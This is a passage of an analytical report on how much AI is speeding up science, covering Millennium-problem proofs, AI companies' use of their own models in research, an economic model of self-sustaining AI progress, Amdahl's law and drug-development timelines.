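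The evidence for a higher discovery rate is stronger in mathematics than in any other field covered so far. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, and then two more, and part of a third, appeared to be solved within 11 weeks. But these are too few events to project a future rate. At that pace the list would be finished within months, while mathematicians will keep asking new questions. The companies also used enormous computing power on these particular problems, and OpenAI's agents attempted every open Millennium problem in September but solved only one.

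It is less clear how much AI speeds up a given piece of mathematics, because nobody has timed people and AI on the same work. The table lists the times people have stated.

| Work | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short proofs by GPT-5 | Seconds | An hour or more, estimated by Gowers |
| Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve | Up to a few hours | Much longer, according to its users |
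| Finding the Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours, about 10,000 agents | Unknown |
| Translating that proof into Lean | 17 hours | 132,800 person-hours, estimated |
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | Computing equal to 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 6 weeks, with a specialist | Unknown |

The evidence also supports the view that the bottleneck is shifting to checking and understanding. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean at Imperial College, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Caraiani argues that mathematics was never only about proving results, and that mathematicians also need to know why they are true. On her view, mathematicians could double the number of theorems in a field without learning twice as much about it. Better AI could relieve this bottleneck too, by shortening and explaining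 proofs, but Claude's 250,000 pages suggest that AI has so far improved faster at finding proofs than at explaining them.

Most working mathematicians have also been unable to use the model that produced the largest batch of results, the October manuscripts. OpenAI had not released that model when it published the manuscripts, although it was giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its public models. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and few university departments could spend millions of dollars on one problem. Caraiani worries that the growing influence of AI companies will increase inequality among researchers.

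## AI researchers at the companies that build AI

Researchers at AI companies can use unreleased models that most mathematicians cannot. AI tools should help these researchers more than most other scientists because they work mainly in code, which LLMs handle well, and can run many of their experiments entirely on computers, without waiting for cells to grow. Better AI might also help them build still better AI. The companies call the extreme case, in which AI designs and builds its own successor, recursive self-improvement.

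### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines that a tracking system attributes to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary software generated.

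Estimates of the share of code written by AI vary with what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson's company-wide estimate of 70 to 90 percent, while Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI wrote all of his code.

Even an exact share of code written by Claude would be a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. If engineers write 1,000 lines a day, as they always have, and Claude adds 4,000 lines of tools that nobody would otherwise have built, Claude writes 80 percent of the code but the engineers finish their original work no sooner. After the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, about seven of every eight lines are additional to the old amount, and their effect on research depends on what they are for.

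Coding is also only one step in testing an idea. A team might need ten weeks to test a new training method, with three weeks for coding, five for training runs, and two for planning and interpreting results. If Claude wrote nearly all the code and cut the coding to one week, including review, the test would take eight weeks and be 1.25 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

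In September Anthropic published an index that covers more than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

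Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. A model may rate the work of similar models too highly, and outsiders cannot check the ratings without access to the records. Like the share of code, the 26 percent measures who does the work, not how long it takes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on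 a dead end count the same as eight hours spent solving the problem.

The agents also needed help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An intervention might be a single sentence, so the agent may still have saved most of a day. But someone had to notice that the agent needed correcting. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

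### What researchers say about their speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The estimate covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which makes it more useful than a count of lines of code.

The respondents still had to imagine working without AI, as scientists did in OpenAI's and Google's surveys. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's assessment of earlier models. It notes that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, as METR's first trial with developers had shown. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

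In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would not have been done otherwise, so nobody saved four years, just as nobody saved the "billion years" attributed to AlphaFold.

OpenAI measured researchers' activity instead of their opinions. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and researchers asked for help less often in a main technical support channel. Both changes are consistent with a real speedup, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

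### Research with and without a score

Agents do best when a program can score their results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so training a real model did not become 52 times faster.

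In another experiment, Anthropic let AI agents choose their own methods for studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers achieved 23 percent of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents achieved 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

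Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables encounters data unlike what it was built for. Since neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the answers.

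An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers who had worked on the original study graded the paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly chosen and did not support the conclusions.

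The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human researchers' own early approaches. When a small test failed, the agents moved to a less ambitious claim instead of designing a better test or starting again. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A reviewing program rejected every draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

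Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that runaway self-improvement was near. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence that those agents could not replace a researcher on such questions, but it did not measure how much time they could save a researcher.

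Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at the judgment these agents lacked. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had models propose a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when people had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

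People disagree about how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. It says researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and that agents can already help with this work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that progress may not require the kind of open-ended research they tested. If so, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they still can't write a good conference paper.

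### Has AI progress already sped up?

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models because it wrote much of the code. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reported that he called for a broader slowdown of AI development in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called on companies to slow down voluntarily. Both men know more about their companies' research than outsiders do, but their calls for a slowdown do not measure how fast that research is going.

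The public evidence Anthropic offers is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. That length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Anthropic's examples are about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

By these figures, the length grew more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second. The faster growth came before Claude wrote more than a few percent of Anthropic's code. Three models are too few to establish that progress slowed, and the measurements are uncertain. Still, the examples don't show that coding agents caused the acceleration.

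Other inputs were growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To find out what AI contributed, researchers would need to know how fast models would have improved with the same people and chips but without AI help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for this.

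### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Amodei could be right that AI has sped up research even if the answer is no. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

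Their model follows a loop. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so that the same computing power produces a more capable model. The more capable model then helps with research. Working against this, improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The acceleration sustains itself if:

**return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1**

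The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. To maintain the pace, researchers have had to double their effort for each doubling of efficiency. The capability points come from an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last term at 6.5, measuring efficiency on a logarithmic scale, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

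Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

**ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point**

At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about half. Without more people or chips, each further doubling would take longer than the last. The group concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

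This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and their other values unchanged, the required gain falls from 15 to about 7 percent per point. The table compares both thresholds with different productivity gains over the same 16 points. The first two gains are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in METR's survey for the value of their work.

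| Gain in research productivity | Gain per point | Enough if efficiency triples each year? | Enough if it grows tenfold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | No | No |
| 2 times | 4% | No | No |
| 4 times | 9% | No | Yes |
| 12 times | 16% | Yes | Yes |

The tenfold estimate is not conclusive, because research effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. The fourfold gain is probably too high as well. People's work is also only one input to research, so if AI makes researchers four times as productive but they have no more chips for experiments, research effort rises less than fourfold.

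An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the current gain would be about 17 percent per point, above even the higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think newer models probably add more per point than older ones did, so an estimate covering the past two years may already be out of date.

Chips could limit the loop even if agents became excellent researchers. According to an estimate the group cites, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some improved algorithms also help only in larger models, which need more chips. Easy improvements can also run out, since even a perfect agent can only double the speed of software that uses half of a chip's capacity. So progress might come in spurts, with AI quickly improving one part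 of the process until another part holds it back.

Better data could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and agents, and how fast their algorithms improve. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Randomly assigning extra staff or computing power to different teams would be more expensive, but it would measure what limits AI research far more directly than counting code does.

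Which abilities improve also matters to scientists elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then solve old mathematical problems and help chemists design materials on computers, while fields that depend on messier evidence advance slowly. A biologist would get better software, but not necessarily a model that can identify which experiment to run.

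## From faster tasks to faster discovery

Whether faster coding and writing lead to more discoveries depends on the rest of the research project. The table lists the main studies covered so far, ordered from single tasks to discoveries.

| People studied | Tools and date | Quantity measured | Effect of AI | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced software developers (METR) | Code editor with Claude, early 2025 | Time per task | Speedup of 0.84 | Randomized, few people |
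| 57 developers (METR) | Newer coding tools, from August 2025 | Time per task | Speedup of 1.04 to 1.22 | Randomized, but many avoided working without AI |
| 5 data scientists reproducing papers | GPT-5.4 agent, 2026 | Time per attempt | Speedup of 2.11 | Small trial, answers unchecked |
| 251 academic ChatGPT users (OpenAI) | ChatGPT, 2026 | Users' estimate of time per task | Speedup of 1.9 | Survey of volunteers |
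| More than 600 scientists (Google) | Various, 2026 | Users' estimate of hours saved | Nearly 7 a week, about 1.2 overall | Survey |
| Antibody designers (Chai Discovery) | Chai-2, 2025 | Hit rate | 16%, against about 0.1% before | Laboratory tests, no comparison team |
| Authors of arXiv preprints | Chatbots, 2023–24 | Preprints | 7% to 25% more | Comparisons of adopters, disputed |
| Social scientists | Chatbots, 2023–25 | Journal articles | 72% more in 2025 | Matched comparison, probably too high |
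| Biologists who use protein structures | AlphaFold 2, 2021–24 | Papers on proteins without a known structure | 16% to 25% more than on other proteins | Natural experiment |
| Drug researchers | AlphaFold 2, 2021–24 | Drug-binding tests on those proteins | 2% more (22% fewer to 34% more) | Natural experiment |
| Users of Co-Scientist and Robin | LLM agents, 2025–26 | Drug ideas that work in cells | A handful of drugs | No comparison group |
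| AI companies and mathematicians | Newest models, 2026 | Millennium problems apparently solved | 2 and part of a third in 11 weeks, after 1 in 26 years | Public record, very large computing budgets |

The effects mostly get smaller towards the bottom of the table. Scientists say AI makes their tasks almost twice as fast, but the more careful estimates for preprints show a gain of at most a quarter, and the effect on drug-binding tests is too small to detect. However, these studies cover different people and tools. The studies that count papers and structures cover tools from 2021 to 2025, while the largest task speedups come from 2026, so older tools may explain some of the difference.

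METR's first trial and mathematics are exceptions to the pattern in which time saved on tasks is often lost at later stages. The trial found a slowdown, so there was no gain to lose. In mathematics, the clearest change is in discoveries.

The two AlphaFold 2 estimates are easier to compare because both measure the effects of the same release, the first on basic research and the second on drug discovery. But the second estimate is too imprecise to confirm that the effect was smaller in drug discovery.

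### From writing code to software that people use

The best evidence that gains shrink comes from software, where researchers can follow the same people through every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

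Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that other people can install.

The gain seems to disappear entirely when measured by use. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, slightly in some and sharply in others, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. A growing share of apps had almost no users. The data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or people need more time to find them.

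Selection bias could still inflate all these figures, although Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no similar rise when people adopted coding tools without AI. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, report a much smaller effect on coding. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. The size of the coding gain is therefore uncertain, but a bias that inflated every stage equally would not explain why releases rose so much less than code.

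Like a software release, a paper comes out only after somebody has combined, checked and approved many pieces of work. Scientists often have to wait for experiments as well, so they could lose more of the initial gain than developers do. But a single important analysis can matter more than a hundred ordinary ones, and counts of releases or papers would miss that difference.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up the whole. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *p* of it run *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

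**project speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Even if *s* becomes infinite, the project speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If AI speeds up several stages by different amounts, each stage's share is divided by its own speedup.

A hypothetical project takes 100 weeks. The example assumes that AI speeds up reading and writing by a factor of 1.9, the figure from OpenAI's survey, and coding by a generous factor of 3.

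| Stage | Weeks without AI | Speedup | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 20 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Coding | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Experiments and waiting | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Whole project | 100 | 1.3 | 77.2 |

The project finishes about 23 weeks sooner, a speedup of 1.3. If AI did all the reading, writing and coding instantly, the project would still take 60 weeks, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.67. Making the coding 6 times as fast instead of 3 would save 3.3 more weeks, whereas shortening the experiments by a tenth would save 6 weeks.

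To match the tenfold speedup in Amodei's forecast, the laboratory would have to finish in ten weeks. Reading, writing and coding alone take 17 weeks with AI. Even if they took no time, the laboratory would have to fit 60 weeks of experiments and waiting into ten.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman uses the same law to reach a more pessimistic result. If reviewing literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, he writes, making them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration. OpenAI's and Google's surveys together suggest that the tasks scientists now do with AI used to fill more than a third of their working week. But a task's share of working hours is not the same as its share of a project's duration, because a scientist can read papers while her mice grow.

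According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan said it takes about 12 years to get a finished drug candidate approved. He thinks AI could sharply cut the delays caused by missing information and slow operations, which make up about 40 percent of that time. Tests in cells, animals and people account for the rest and won't shrink much. He expects the total to fall to seven or eight years.

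By Amdahl's law, removing the whole 40 percent would leave 7.2 years, a 1.67-fold speedup, as in the hypothetical project. Narasimhan's forecast therefore requires AI to eliminate nearly all the delay it can affect. He also sits on Anthropic's board, which gives him an interest in the matter.

The law can also overestimate the gain, because it treats the other stages as unchanged. If AI produces more papers and proposals, checking them may take longer. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive. If longer queues added 23 weeks to the hypothetical project, they would cancel the entire gain.

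Software development seems to have this problem. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra code can make up for a lack of human work at the next stage, on a scale where zero means not at all. Their estimate is 0.25, while Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5. If code and human work mattered equally and AI supplied unlimited code, output could at most double under Amdahl's law, but could rise by only about 26 percent with a value of 0.25. One likely reason is that developers have to review the additional code.

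### Shortening the slow stages

Some companies are trying to speed up the experiments themselves. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Of the laboratory's six parts, only drug design uses AI directly. The others are computing infrastructure for machine learning, rapid synthesis, quality control, cell tests and mouse tests.

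Capable saved time mainly by reorganising laboratory work. It built its own animal facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance, and keeps veterinarians and animal researchers on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from the laboratory and not from AI. That is mostly fair, but a fast laboratory also makes fast design more valuable. Cutting design from two weeks to a day hardly matters when testing takes six months, but when testing takes a day, it shortens the whole round from 15 days to two.

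The 24-hour figure is the company's own, and it can't cover effects that take longer than a day to appear. A drug that slows ageing in mice will still need months or years of testing. Most university laboratories also don't have the money for standby staff and empty cages. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that automated laboratories suit only some fields and are expensive to build.

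AI can also shorten some of the delays in clinical trials. Fick and Erman (2026), in *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions*, report that Novartis used AI when choosing sites for a 14,000-person trial of a cholesterol drug. Site selection usually takes four to six weeks, but Novartis did it in a two-hour meeting. The task was much faster, but a trial that follows patients for years ends only about a month sooner as a result. Novartis says such savings can add up to months over a development programme, and GSK aims to make all its trials 15 percent faster with AI and other digital tools.

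Manufacturing paperwork also took up to 75 percent of some chemists' working time at the biotechnology company Enveda, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*. In one test, Claude cut the time to review 1,061 pages from more than 25 hours to under three, and it found all 11 problems people had found, plus seven more. If the chemists spend the saved hours in the laboratory, this could help more than a better hypothesis generator would. But the figures come from Anthropic and its partner, and cover a single assessment.

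### Better experiments, fewer rounds and more projects

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for a project whose steps stay the same. AI could exceed that limit by changing which steps a project needs or how many projects a laboratory can run.

A scientist who chooses better experiments wastes less time on wrong ones. In an example Google DeepMind gives from the liver fibrosis work with Co-Scientist, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs himself, and neither helped in tests on human liver cells. Co-Scientist chose three, and two of them blocked fibrosis. Most tests of AI co-scientists lack such a comparison with an expert, but this one covers only five drugs. If two of the five work and the picks were random, Co-Scientist's three would include both 30 percent of the time. Google's earlier announcement also reported an effect for every drug it showed, which is hard to reconcile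 with this account.

Better designs can also remove rounds of work. Novo Nordisk says AI cut the number of cycles it needs to design, make and test molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each cycle from eight weeks to four, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Together, these changes would shorten the work from about 64 weeks to 12, making it 5.3 times as fast. Shorter cycles alone would have made it twice as fast. In the same report, Sanofi says an AI-based approach let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, saving at least a year.

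These examples show how a project can skip a slow stage. But they are companies' claims about their own projects, and nobody ran the same projects without AI. Novo Nordisk's newer molecules might have been easier to design. Even real savings at this stage shorten drug development only a little. At Novartis, the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. If approval takes another 12 years, the total falls from 15 years to between 13.5 and 14, a speedup of at most 1.11 times.

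The discovery rate can rise even if no project gets faster, because it also depends on how many projects succeed and how many run at once. In a steady state:

**findings per year = projects under way × share that succeed ÷ years per project**

Suppose a company has 100 drug candidates in development, each takes 12 years, and 8 percent succeed. It would get about 0.67 approvals a year. Narasimhan thinks AI could double the success rate to 16 percent, mainly through better predictions of safety and better-designed molecules. If development time also fell to 7.5 years, the company would get 2.1 approvals a year, 3.2 times as many as before. Even with both improvements, it would need more than 300 candidates in development at once to get ten times the original number of approvals.

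So the discovery rate could rise tenfold even where projects can't be sped up tenfold. But the example treats failures as if they took as long as successes, and it relies on an executive's forecasts. The company would also have to pay for many more trials each year and find patients for them. Narasimhan himself says the biggest challenge is still finding out whether a target is the right one for the disease.

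Some evidence suggests that AI helps small teams take on more. The founder of Mithril Medicine used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories and got promising results in mice in under 18 months, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development*. Anthropic has since bought the company, which works on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, and expects human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Mathematicians can take on much more, because OpenAI's model could attempt about 4,000 problems without a laboratory. In biology, more ideas may only add to the backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists reported in Google's survey.

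AI can also lead scientists to study questions that nobody would otherwise have studied. The clearest case is AlphaFold 2, which seems to have drawn biologists to proteins without a known structure. Bristol Myers Squibb says it would not have developed one of its candidates for sickle cell anaemia without its AI systems. Amdahl's law can't describe such gains, since there is no original project to compare with. The gains are also easy to exaggerate, because a company can rarely know what its scientists would have tried instead.

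### Sceptics and the late payoff

Blekhman argues that AI mostly speeds up work that doesn't limit the pace of biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it comes at all. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Universities must approve experiments on animals and people, and lawyers must agree on who may share data and materials. He thinks AI currently improves almost none of this and that funding a proposal within four weeks would save far more time than analysing a data set ten times as fast.

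His list explains well why single projects take so long. It is less convincing as a limit on a whole field, because scientists usually work on other projects while they wait for a grant or a litter of mice. Still, a laboratory that writes its grant application in half the time doesn't get more money if every other laboratory does the same. Some of the delays he lists are paperwork and searching, which the Novartis and Enveda examples suggest AI can reduce.

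*Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the stronger claim that AI could slow discovery by producing more papers. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they find that progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. For example, the number of breakthrough papers and patents has been roughly constant, and scientists rated Nobel-winning work from the 1980s about as important as work from earlier decades. They compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

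Part of their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When too many appear, readers rely on famous ones, and a new idea has less chance of being noticed. Errors are another concern, because other scientists waste time building on false results. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before chatbots became common.

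The evidence is fairly strong that progress has slowed relative to the number of papers and researchers, but much weaker that the flood of papers caused the slowdown. Research may instead have become harder, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown. They also acknowledge that their measures are imperfect. For example, one widely used measure of disruptive research does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. Preprint authors who started using LLMs cited slightly newer and less famous papers, the opposite of what we would expect if the attention argument were right.

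Optimists can reply that important technologies often raise productivity only after a long delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after companies had changed how they worked. Similarly, most factory owners kept their existing layouts when they first adopted electricity, and the full gains came only when they redesigned their factories around it.

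Blekhman accepts this history but draws a different lesson from it. The gains came because organisations changed, so he expects science to benefit only if funders, universities and journals change too. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly scientific institutions can reorganise. Past cases are not a reliable guide to how long this will take, and the claim that benefits will come later is hard to test because, in the early years, a delayed benefit looks the same as no benefit.

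Some research teams may already be reorganising. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors took part in each task than earlier trends predicted, and each author did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together, while teams of established collaborators changed much less, which fits the idea that old habits delay the benefits of new tools.

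The timing does not prove that AI caused the change, because the study has no data on which teams used AI. The study also does not show that the reorganised teams discovered more. But if three people can now do work that used to take five, the other two could start another project, provided they can get funding and laboratory space.

### Field-wide indicators since 2023

The clearest changes across whole fields are in the number of papers. Nee and colleagues found that arXiv listings in the first eight months of 2026 rose sharply in mathematics and by 16.5 percent in physics. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 54.7 percent, which might happen if AI replaced some of the help that co-authors used to provide. The researchers did not measure the value of the new knowledge, which they treat as a separate quantity that takes years to judge.

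Output can also grow quickly without chatbots. Nee and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of articles published worldwide rose from 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, a 47 percent increase before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing in March 2026, most of them at an early stage, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque of the University of Chicago, who helped compile the list, expects a sharp increase within three years, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. But he doesn't expect regulators to approve the drugs any sooner, because human trials and regulation remain bottlenecks, and he doesn't know whether more of the drugs will succeed. The count can also rise because companies apply the AI label more freely.

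Mathematics is the only field where the rate of important discoveries appears to have risen noticeably, and that judgment rests on a few famous problems. In structural biology, laboratories submitted experimental structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold 2 as before. The measures of progress that Narayanan and Kapoor collected all use data from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether anything has changed since 2023.

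New data will not settle the question quickly. Citation-based measures lag because other scientists must first publish papers that build on a finding. Prizes take even longer. In 1970, about 90 percent of the papers behind that year's Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50 percent. At the 2015 rate, about half of the 2026 discoveries that eventually win a Nobel Prize would win it after 2046.
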